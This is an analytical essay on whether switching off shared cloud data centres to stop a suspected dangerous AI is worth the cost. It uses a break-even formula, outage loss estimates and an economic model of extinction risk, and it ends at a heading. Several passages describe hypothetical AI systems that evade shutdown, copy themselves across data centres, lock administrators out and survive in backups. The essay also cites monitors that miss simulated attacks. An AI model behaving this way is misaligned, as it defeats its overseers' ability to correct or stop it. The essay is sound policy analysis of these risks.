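# Accepting a temporary cloud outage to stop a dangerous AI: costs, benefits and decisions under uncertainty

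## The decision and how to calculate it

A precautionary shutdown of the cloud is the deliberate switching-off of shared data centres to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) that someone suspects is about to cause a catastrophe. Whoever decides does not know whether the danger is real. Waiting does no harm if the suspicion is wrong but could allow a catastrophe if it is right, while a shutdown does harm either way because hospitals, banks and other businesses run on the same machines. Shutdowns can vary in scale. An operator could switch off the part of the cloud where the suspect system seems to be running, or a government could order much of the cloud off. People who favour a shutdown argue that even a painful temporary outage would do far less harm than an uncontrolled AI could. The calculation behind that argument is simple, and most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into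 it.

The cloud is computing power that customers rent over the internet. Providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the machines in large data centres, and customers use as much as they need. According to Uptime Institute (2024), a firm that studies data centres, cloud customers pay afterwards for what they used, while a firm with its own servers usually buys them upfront and is limited to their capacity. Uptime Institute expects developers to do most of their AI training in the cloud because they can add capacity there in small steps, up to a very large scale. A dangerous AI and a hospital's booking system could therefore run in the same data centre, under the same operator.

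Email, card payments, medical records, airline check-in and much of government now depend on cloud services. Every cloud service relies on central management and data centres (Fortune, 2023), so a fault there can affect users everywhere. In January 2023, a fault at Microsoft kept millions of people out of their email and meetings. Even a failure at one site can disrupt services elsewhere. Wilkins, in *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*, describes how an overheating site in Virginia went down. Amazon's engineers moved traffic to other sites, but the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still lost its core trading services for an extended period.

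The AI in question is a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people across most tasks and pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action can help an AI achieve many different objectives, so a system with a badly specified objective might acquire them, and might evade a shutdown, without any hostile intent. They add that this does not mean every capable AI will seek power. The result people fear is loss of control, where an AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

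Experts disagree about how seriously to take the risk of rogue AI. Several researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned in September 2026 that rogue AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, pointed to AI agents that had already acted against people's instructions. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the best-known arguments that a capable AI would be hard to switch off, and concludes that a clearer view of the problem may weaken the traditional case for existential risk. Sceptical readers can still use the calculation below by assigning the danger a low probability.

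### From Turing to Yudkowsky

The idea of cutting the power is about as old as the computer. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", the mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that think better than people do. He mentioned in passing that people might keep them subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that the species should feel greatly humbled even so. In another talk from the same period he was less reassuring, and said that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control.

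In 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to pause their largest projects for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had warned of superintelligence for two decades, replied in *Time* magazine that six months was nowhere near enough. He called on governments to shut down all the large computing clusters where companies train advanced AI, stop large training runs everywhere, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, with no exception for armies or states.

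People sometimes cite his article as the origin of the case for an emergency outage, but he proposed an indefinite worldwide halt that would begin before anyone builds the dangerous system. An emergency outage would begin later, when a particular system is already running and suspected of being dangerous, and proponents of the outage promise to restore service. The outage would cost a few days or weeks of cloud services, whereas an indefinite halt would give up the value of the forgone AI every year it lasted.

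Work on the emergency version is more recent and more practical. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that run only with a valid authorisation, which would let someone cut off an AI's computing power remotely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that governments should be able to shut down dangerous systems rapidly, and notes that they may not consider such plans until there is an emergency.

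### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, meaning that the AI will cause the catastrophe unless something stops it. Three more quantities complete the calculation:

- C, the outage cost, is everything a shutdown costs, including lost output, deaths and new dangers it creates.
- L, the catastrophe loss, is the value of what the world loses if the AI acts and nobody stops it.
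- e, the effectiveness, is the fraction by which a shutdown lowers the chance of catastrophe when the danger is real. A shutdown that always works has an e of 1; one that never works has an e of 0.

With two choices and two possible states of the world, there are four outcomes, each with its cost:

| | The danger is real (probability p) | There is no real danger (probability 1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
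| Shut down | C + (1 − e) × L | C |
| Wait | L | 0 |

The top right cell is the false alarm, where the outage happens but there was no dangerous AI to stop. The top left cell still includes part of L because a shutdown can fail.

To compare the rows, weight each cell by its probability and add. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Shutting down has an expected cost of C + p × (1 − e) × L, since the decision-maker pays C in both columns. Shutting down is the better choice when

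C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L.

Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both sides leaves

C < p × e × L,

and dividing by e × L gives

p > C / (e × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Shutting down is better than waiting only if the probability of danger is higher than this. If C is larger than e × L, the break-even probability is above 1, so the outage would not be justified even if the danger were certain.

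Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, the "cost-loss model", which Richardson traces back to 1922 in *Predictability and economic value*. Someone who can pay C to protect against bad weather that would otherwise cost L should do so whenever the forecast probability exceeds C/L. The model assumes that protection always works, so e is 1 and drops out. Richardson collects values of C/L from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. With a ratio of 0.125, a highway authority should grit the roads once the chance of ice exceeds one in eight.

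Some conditions that make the model work for roads are missing here. Richardson's decision-maker can put every consequence into numbers and cares only about average expense over many occasions, whereas a catastrophe of this kind might happen once. People also dispute whether expected value is the right guide to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The forecasts also have to be reliable. Weather forecasters achieve this by checking thousands of past forecasts against the weather that followed and correcting the bias. No such record exists for superintelligences, so p is a judgement, and two careful people could easily differ on it by a factor of a hundred.

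### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They are round, and nobody measured the important ones.

Suppose that a week's outage costs a tenth of the world's output for that week. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) puts world output for 2025 at $117.2 trillion, or about $2.25 trillion a week, so C is about $0.22 trillion. The tenth is a guess, to be checked against the measured costs of real outages such as CrowdStrike's in 2024 and Amazon's in 2025. Suppose also that e is 0.2, meaning that when the danger is real, the shutdown prevents the catastrophe one time in five. Finally, suppose that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Economists price risks to life with the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If we assume a value of $1 million per life, L is $8,000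 trillion, or about 68 years of world output.

Then e × L is $1,600 trillion, and

C / (e × L) = 0.22 / 1,600 ≈ 0.00014,

or about 1 in 7,000.

At p = 1 in 1,000, waiting has an expected cost of $8 trillion and shutting down has an expected cost of about $6.6 trillion, so shutting down is better even though it would fail four times in five. At p = 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $0.08 trillion for waiting and about $0.28 trillion for shutting down, so waiting is better.

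Some changes to the inputs barely affect the threshold. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) revised output for 2025 up to $118.2 trillion and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, which moves C to $0.23 or $0.24 trillion and leaves the threshold near 1 in 7,000. Deaths during the outage also count toward C at the same $1 million each, so 100,000 deaths would add $0.1 trillion and raise the threshold to roughly 1 in 5,000. Larger errors change the threshold in proportion. If the outage costs ten times as much or works a tenth as often, the threshold rises to about 1 in 700, and if both are true, it rises to about 1 in 70.

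Even 1 in 70 is far below the 1 in 8 that justifies gritting a road. The argument for accepting an outage therefore looks very strong at first sight, almost entirely because L is so large.

### Five assumptions

The example favours a shutdown at small probabilities only if five things are true.

1. The loss is that large. Serious harm from AI is much easier to argue for than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an extinction argument must also explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, for a population spread over the whole planet. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of its scenarios by analogy with past disasters, among them Hurricane Maria, which did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico. Against a loss of that size, a $0.22 trillion outage is a bad bargain even when the danger is certain. The same goes for a catastrophe that kills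 a million people, at the example's prices and effectiveness: e × L is then $0.2 trillion, slightly less than C.

2. The shutdown works. Someone has to notice the danger in time, find the machines involved and be able to reach them. One scenario in *The Loss of Control Playbook* has the AI copy itself to data centres around the world. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that an AI which had spread to personal computers would be much harder to shut down, and that tracking down a rogue system might be "effectively impossible". The 0.2 in the example stands in for all of this. It could be far too high, and if an outage gave the AI a reason to act sooner, e could even be negative.

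3. The outage is temporary and recoverable. Stopping an AI for now (containment) is a different job from removing it so that services can safely return (neutralisation). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that an AI may survive in a contained state, but requires responders to end its capacity to operate freely before recovery begins. If that takes a year, the outage may last a year. At the same weekly cost the threshold would rise to about 1 in 140, and the weekly cost would hardly stay the same once firms started to fail and medical supplies ran short.

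4. No cheaper option does nearly as well. Salesforce's MuleSoft, a business software maker, already sells a switch that can halt a single AI agent or a whole company account, as Axios reports. Suppose that a partial shutdown cost a tenth as much as the full one, $0.022 trillion, and had an e of 0.15. It would be worth ordering at about 1 in 55,000. Going on to the full shutdown would add $0.198 trillion of cost and only 0.05 of effectiveness, which is worth it only above 1 in 2,000 or so. Between those two probabilities the partial shutdown is the best of the three choices, although a comparison of the full shutdown with waiting alone would favour the full one from 1 in 7,000 upwards.

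5. Alarms are rare. If every alarm carried exactly the break-even probability, a government that obeyed them all would order about 7,000 week-long outages for each real danger, or some 135 years of outage. The sums would still balance on paper, because the formula prices the last outage the same as the first, but no public would put up with it. False alarms are tolerable where a pause is cheap. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tells its responders to pause suspicious activity by its own agents unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. Making the monitors less sensitive would cut the number of false alarms, at the price of missing more real attacks, and they already miss many: in a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, half went undetected in all ten trials.

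## What cloud outages cost: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Amazon in 2025

The worked example uses a guess that a week without the cloud would cost a tenth of the world's output for that week. Nobody has ever switched off the whole cloud, so the guess can only be checked against smaller failures and insurers' models of larger ones. Two recent failures are well documented: a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, and a breakdown at Amazon's data centres in Virginia in October 2025. The CrowdStrike update crashed individual computers, so it did not strictly cause a cloud outage, but it shows what happens when airlines, banks and hospitals lose their systems on the same morning.

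### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's software runs on business computers and watches for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company released an update with 21 input fields where the software expected 20, according to Actuarial Review. The software then tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

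Repairs took much longer than 78 minutes because crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to fix many of them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

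The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). It covers the 500 largest US companies by revenue, except Microsoft. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages and monitors thousands of online services, identified 124 disrupted companies, about a quarter of the list. It modelled their losses rather than adding up figures from company accounts. The average was $44 million per disrupted company (Parametrix, *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion*, 2024). Healthcare companies had the largest estimated losses, at $1.94 billion (CIO Dive), while six airlines lost an estimated $860 million in total and manufacturers $36 million (Claims Journal, 2024). The estimate omits smaller firms, other countries, and knock-on losses at businesses that relied on the disrupted companies.

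Advisory Board (2024) reports that Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all its scheduled non-urgent surgery, procedures and visits. One doctor could not see patients' electronic records or send prescriptions to pharmacies, and his staff went back to writing everything on paper. Delays and missing records can hurt people, but these accounts give no count of deaths, and Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate leaves out the cost of any that occurred.

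Parametrix also warns insurers against treating the CrowdStrike outage as their main guide to cloud failures. Hospitals use CrowdStrike heavily, but Parametrix found in its analyses that they were less exposed to outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Amazon's Virginia region, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions. Northern Virginia is one of the largest, and many AWS services elsewhere in the world rely on it for jobs such as checking logins. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage there began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 with the address record for DynamoDB, a database service. Two automated programs were updating the record at once. One was running late and overwrote the new version with an old one, which the other then deleted as out of date. This left the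 record blank, so other software could no longer find the database. Many of Amazon's own services store their information in DynamoDB, so they began to fail too.

Engineers found the fault in 50 minutes and had repaired the record by 2:25 am, but recovery took roughly another 12 hours. Virtual computers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones. The system that tracks Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with them during the fault. It had so many servers to reconnect to that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and it stopped making progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers cut the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. A backlog of network settings then caused automatic health checks to take working machines out of service. Most services were normal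 by 2:20 pm, though some customers' data warehouses stayed down until the next morning.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) found some disruption at about 30% of the more than 7,000 online service companies it monitors. The outage disrupted Venmo payments, Robinhood share trading, Lyft rides, Zoom calls and ordering at McDonald's. Parametrix estimated that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million, and noted that the worst phase came overnight, when less business was at stake.

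CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, probably towards the lower end. Insurers' losses are a poor measure of the total cost because most cyber policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours. Even so, CyberCube's and Parametrix's estimates are both far below the early guesses of up to hundreds of billions of dollars that PC Gamer reported the day after the outage. Neither company lists hospitals among the services hit, which is weak evidence that patients came to little harm.

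### The Gulf data centres, March 2026

Both of those outages ended because engineers could repair the software. In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Fortune (2026) reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Cloud customers usually protect themselves by keeping a copy of their systems in a second data centre nearby. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this did not help here because the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones together.

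Amazon moved work to other parts of the world, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that repairs would take months. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* cites a Forbes figure of $150 million in credits to customers. That figure excludes repairs and customers' own losses, so it is weak evidence about C. The episode is more useful as evidence that a long local outage is survivable when the work can be moved elsewhere.

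### Why a week does not cost seven times a day

Some of the activity that a short outage stops is only delayed. Amazon's systems worked through their queued messages once service returned, and a hospital can rebook much of the surgery it cancels. A shopper who cannot place an order on Monday may place it on Tuesday or buy from a competitor, in which case the sale still counts towards the economy. Company losses therefore overstate the world's permanent loss from a day's outage.

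Other losses grow as an outage continues, and insurers have good reason to estimate by how much, since one long outage could bring them thousands of claims at once. Parametrix's *Cloud Outage and the Fortune 500* (2024) models outages of one and two days. *Cloud Down* (2018), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the risk-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, estimates the losses of 12.4 million US businesses if one provider went offline in every region for up to 11 days.

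| What fails | For how long | Loss | Whose losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's Virginia region | 24 hours | $3.4 billion | Fortune 500 |
| Amazon's Virginia region | 48 hours | $7.8 billion | Fortune 500 |
| Several providers' US east coast regions | 24 hours | $4.3 billion | Fortune 500 |
| All Amazon's North American regions | 24 hours | $11.4 billion | Fortune 500 |
| The largest provider, everywhere | half a day to 1 day | $5.9 billion | US businesses |
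| The largest provider, everywhere | 3 to 6 days | $14.7 billion | US businesses |
| The largest provider, everywhere | 5.5 to 11 days | $23.8 billion | US businesses |

These are models of complete failures, and the October outage cost much less than the losses they project. At the hourly rate of Parametrix's 24-hour Virginia scenario, 14.5 hours would have cost the Fortune 500 about $2 billion. Parametrix estimated that the actual outage cost all US companies about a quarter to a third of that. The loss was probably lower because machines that were already running stayed up and most Americans were asleep during the worst of the outage.

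In the Virginia scenarios, doubling the length of the outage multiplies the loss by 2.3. Manufacturing is not among the five worst-hit industries after one day but is the worst hit after two, because by then firms can no longer manage their stock, and supply chains begin to suffer. An earlier Parametrix estimate for several Amazon regions also slightly more than doubles, from $9.5 billion for 24 hours to $20.2 billion for 48 (Carrier Management, 2023). Cash problems would presumably worsen with time too, since most firms can go a day without sending invoices, but many could not pay wages after a month.

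Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide get the opposite result. Their three-to-six-day outage lasts about six times as long as their shortest one but costs only 2.5 times as much. Slow recovery explains part of this. They assume that once service returns, a firm takes one to seven days (2.7 on average) to get back to normal, and that its losses shrink steadily over that time. That adds about 1.3 days' worth of full losses to any outage, which makes short outages look expensive per day.

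Backup plans explain much of the rest. Lloyd's and AIR assume that 27% of firms with a turnover under $1 billion have a backup working on the first day, and that half of all such firms have one within a week. For larger firms, the figures are 44% and 80%. A working backup cuts a firm's losses by 40% on average. But one of the backups they count is a different cloud provider, and if every provider is off, a firm has only paper and its own computers. On their figures, losing every backup would raise total losses by at most half.

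A bigger problem with the Lloyd's model is that it measures a firm's dependence on the cloud by the share of its sales that arrive electronically. That share is high in manufacturing, so manufacturers bear $8.6 billion of the $14.7 billion. It is very low for hospitals, which take few orders online, but their doctors still need to look up patients' allergies. The model groups healthcare with farming, construction, utilities, government and a few others, and estimates that the whole group would lose less than $32 million over three to six days. By Parametrix's estimate, large US healthcare companies lost about 60 times that in the CrowdStrike outage. The study is also from 2018, and firms have moved much more of their work to the cloud since then.

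### When everything goes off at once

A wider outage hurts each firm more because it leaves fewer working regions to switch to. Parametrix points out that when a group of regions fails, even companies that pay for a backup region may lose money. Losing all of Amazon's North American regions for a day would cost the Fortune 500 more than three times as much as losing Virginia alone.

Nobody has modelled the whole cloud in comparable detail. Parametrix says its scenarios are much less severe than a total global outage, which it considers extremely unlikely, and its methodology leaves out firms that depend on the cloud only through their suppliers. A 2017 study by Lloyd's and the analytics firm Cyence put the cost of a global cloud shutdown to the US, Britain, Canada and the EU at $53 billion, according to eWeek's *Cloud Outage Could Cause $19 Billion in Losses, Lloyd's Estimates*. Adding up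 the losses from each provider separately is not a good substitute because, as Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide explain, a task that needs two services is lost if either fails, so the sum counts it twice.

Then everything has to start again, and large computer systems do not restart instantly. Lloyd's and AIR describe a failure at Amazon in April 2011 that began when a routine change cut storage machines off from one another. When the network came back, the machines all searched for space to copy their data at the same time and used up what was available. Amazon had to bring in more servers and install them by hand, and recovery took more than three days, even though the failure was in a single zone of one region and the rest of Amazon was running.

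After a total shutdown, no working part of the cloud would be left to help restart the rest. The October fault disabled some of the tools Amazon's engineers needed for the repair and stopped customers from opening support requests for almost three hours. With every provider off, logins would wait for databases, databases would wait for address records, and the engineers might have no working chat or email to coordinate the repair. A shutdown could also disrupt the electricity supply. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that demand from AI data centres can already rise or fall within seconds by as much as a city uses, and that the US grid reliability body has repeatedly warned about the effect on the grid. Cutting power to thousands of sites at once would cause a far larger drop, so a shutdown would probably have to proceed in stages.

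No one knows how long a restart would take. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide examined 74 cloud outages from 2009 to 2015, and all of them lasted less than five days.

### A range for C

These losses are easier to compare as a share of output. The October 2025 outage cost US companies about 1% of what the US economy produced in those 14.5 hours. In the longest Lloyd's scenario, an outage at the largest provider lasts a little over eight days on average and costs about 5% of what the US economy then produced in that time. Lloyd's and AIR also give losses for the providers ranked third, tenth and fifteenth. If losses fall steadily with rank, those for the top 15 add up to between 17% and 31% of output, though this sum includes the double counting that Lloyd's and AIR warn about. In Parametrix's scenario of a day without Amazon in North America, the Fortune 500 lose about 23% of an average day's revenue,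 though some of that revenue would arrive later or go to smaller firms.

The low estimate is that the world loses 3% of its output while the cloud is off. This assumes that a total outage would cost only about three times as much per hour as a partial failure in Virginia. For a day or a week, the middle estimate is 10%, as in the worked example, and the high estimate is 30%, near the top of what the insurers' figures imply. For a month, these rise to 20% and 50% as supplies and cash run out. The low estimate stays at 3%, on the optimistic assumption that firms find workarounds as fast as their supplies run down. The table gives C and the break-even probability for each case, with e × L still at $1,600 trillion.

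| Length of outage | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A day | $0.0096 trillion; 1 in 170,000 | $0.032 trillion; 1 in 50,000 | $0.096 trillion; 1 in 17,000 |
| A week | $0.067 trillion; 1 in 24,000 | $0.22 trillion; 1 in 7,000 | $0.67 trillion; 1 in 2,400 |
| A month | $0.29 trillion; 1 in 5,500 | $1.9 trillion; 1 in 840 | $4.8 trillion; 1 in 330 |

World output is the only measured quantity in this table. The dollar losses from October and from the scenarios are modelled estimates, and the percentages are guesses. The estimates give some support to the guesses for a day or a week, but almost none to those for a month, because the longest scenario lasts 11 days. All the percentages are for an outage of the whole cloud. An order that stopped only AI models would cost much less, because most hospital and banking systems would keep running.

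The length of the outage affects C more than the choice between the low and high estimates. Going from a day to a month multiplies the middle estimate of C by about 60, while going from the low to the high estimate at a fixed length multiplies it by 10 to 17. A government that could restart the cloud within a day could therefore justify a shutdown on much weaker evidence than one that would need a month.

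The table leaves out deaths because the records of the two outages don't include a death rate. About 170,000 people die worldwide on an ordinary day. If a week's outage raised daily deaths by 1%, the extra 12,000 deaths would barely change the middle threshold. If a month's outage raised them by 20%, about a million more people would die, which at the example's price per life would change the high threshold from 1 in 330 to about 1 in 280.

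## What preventing a catastrophe is worth: Charles Jones's calculation

In the worked example, the catastrophe loss, L, is $8,000 trillion, more than 1,600 times the high estimate of $4.8 trillion for a month without the cloud. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, is the best-known attempt to put such a loss into an economic model. Jones wrote the paper at Stanford, but since 30 June 2026 he has been on leave and a paid employee of Anthropic, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of a later essay.

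### The price of a life, and COVID-19

When US government agencies write safety rules, they value a statistical life at about $10 million, ten times the figure in the worked example. Jones applies this value to AI and calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

Jones cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that people make sacrifices on this scale. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. He grants that the analogy has many limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

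The response to the pandemic was more like an emergency outage than like the safety spending Jones has in mind, since governments and households stopped part of the economy for a while and then restarted it. But a government deciding whether to switch off the cloud might only suspect that an AI is dangerous, whereas in 2020 everyone could see the hospitals filling up.

### How the model works

A typical person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest. After a period of T years, either everyone dies, with probability δ(x), or everyone goes on to a remaining life worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

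u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u is the wellbeing that consumption brings and β discounts the future. Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much wellbeing today as it adds by making survival more likely. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three numbers:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income to spend, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, both low values, s is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

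The full model lets the returns to spending diminish. Its baseline assumes an extinction risk of 1% over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. A whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

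| Input | Baseline | Spending with a lower value | Spending with a higher value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction risk | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
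| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |
| Future generations that count | none | | 29.5% (one) |

Counting one future generation, no larger than the present one, nearly doubles the best amount to spend. The share of the risk that spending can remove affects the amount almost as much. More effective spending can lower the best amount, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

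Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges around the baseline. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

### Ten years of benefit, one year of cost

These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. After allowing for ageing and discounting, he values removing all the removable risk in the baseline at 60% of one year's GDP. Removing two-thirds of that risk is therefore worth about 40% of a year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years to achieve it adds up to 158%.

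The cause appears to be that the model compares the risk reduction from ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. Under Jones's quick test, some spending is worthwhile if the score is above 1, and the baseline scores 3. Including the cost of all ten years cuts the score to 0.3, and the best amount to spend falls to zero. Spending would then become worthwhile only at an extinction risk of about 3%.

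Jones's conclusion could still hold despite this. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's complaint that many of the survey's questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective.

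The error, if it is one, affects how much to spend but not the size of L. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find that avoiding extinction is worth a great deal, though their model addresses a different question. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they ask how much risk a society should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. They find that even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%.

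### A decade of spending and a week's outage

The spending Jones considers recurs every year, whether or not anything alarming happens, and a government can limit it to whatever amount seems worthwhile. An outage costs nothing until someone orders it. A week-long outage then costs $0.22 trillion, or about 0.19% of a year's world output, and that loss may include deaths, which research grants do not cause.

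The two also cover different periods. A 1% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 52,000 in any given week, well below the break-even probability of 1 in 7,000. So somebody who accepts Jones's baseline risk has no reason to switch off the cloud in an ordinary week. They would need an alarm that indicated the danger was at least seven times likelier than usual. At a 10% risk per decade, the weekly risk is 1 in 5,200, which is above break-even. That still wouldn't justify an outage every week, because the effectiveness of 0.2 assumes there is a particular system to stop. Without such a system to target, a week's outage would mostly postpone the danger by a week.

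The 0.2 in the worked example looks high compared with Jones's assumptions. In his baseline, spending 1% of GDP for ten years removes about 3% of the risk, while the example assumes that an outage removes 20% of it at about a fiftieth of the cost. Perhaps an emergency stop is that cost-effective, since it acts on one machine at the critical moment.

In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) argues generally for accepting economic losses for the sake of safety. He says Americans should get more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the money invested amounts to only a year or two of economic growth. His argument is about slowing AI down. It also applies to a short outage, but much less well to one long enough to bankrupt firms.

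### What different losses do to the threshold

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, puts a price on 12 scenarios in the literature, ranging from theft to extinction, but gives no probabilities. In the table, the cost of the week's outage stays at $0.22 trillion and its effectiveness at 0.2, and only L changes.

| What the AI does | L | Break-even probability |
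| --- | --- | --- |
| Kills everyone, at the US value of $10 million a life | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 73,000 |
| Kills everyone, at $1 million a life | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 7,000 |
| Kills everyone, at $100,000 a life | $800 trillion | 1 in 700 |
| Kills everyone, on the Playbook's estimate | $543.5 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| Helps to cause a pandemic that kills 2 to 2.8 billion | $120 trillion | 1 in 110 |
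| Locks Americans out of their own infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 1 in 12 |
| Starts a US–China conflict | $5.5 trillion | 1 in 5 |
| Causes three months of partial blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 1 in 2 |
| Steals money from banks | $0.003 trillion | never worthwhile |

The evidence needed to justify an outage ranges from a hunch, if the feared harm is extinction, to something close to proof, if it is blackouts. Much of the disagreement about emergency shutdowns is about which row of this table applies.

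The Playbook's extinction figure is weak because of the two numbers it averages. One is Richard Posner's 2004 estimate of $600 trillion, at $50,000 a life, which implies 12 billion people, more than are alive. The other is the total wealth of the world, $487 trillion, which includes the value of people's property but not of their lives.

The $13.3 trillion scenario comes from Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. In it, organisations across the economy adopt an AI that prevents cyberattacks. In 2028 the AI starts to treat human delays as a security risk, locks administrators out and resists shutdown. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People take systems offline, but the AI survives in backups and in software built into devices, and recovery is slow.

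To put a dollar figure on this, Stix and colleagues looked for hurricanes that had closed ports and disrupted healthcare. Hurricane Maria's damage equalled 87% of Puerto Rico's GDP for the year, and the same share of US GDP is $25.4 trillion. Scaling Hurricane Sandy's damage from the 22 million people it hit in New York and New Jersey to the whole US population gives $1.28 trillion. The Playbook uses the midpoint, $13.3 trillion.

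The midpoint of two numbers this far apart mostly reflects the larger one. The break-even probability is 86% with Sandy's figure and 1 in 23 with Maria's. The geometric mean, which treats the two losses more evenly, is $5.7 trillion, and it gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 5. Hurricanes also destroy buildings and power lines, but an AI that changes passwords would not. The loss covers only the United States, while C covers the world.

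This L also overstates the harm that a shutdown would prevent. The harm in the story consists largely of hospitals and ports losing their computers, and a cloud outage would cause some of that itself. Only the harm that an outage would prevent belongs in e × L. In another of the Playbook's scenarios, from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, people shut down an automated economy that has escaped their control, and decades of dislocation follow. The Playbook puts the loss at $16.7 trillion, or 15% of world GDP, by comparison with the Great Depression. Because the shutdown causes this loss, it is an estimate of C. With C at $16.7 trillion, even the extinction case needs a probability of about 1 in 96 to justify a shutdown.

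*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to expect both figures to be large. Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. An AI that damaged the financial system could therefore do harm out of proportion to that system's size, and a cloud outage would disrupt many links at once.

### Is extinction just 8 billion deaths?

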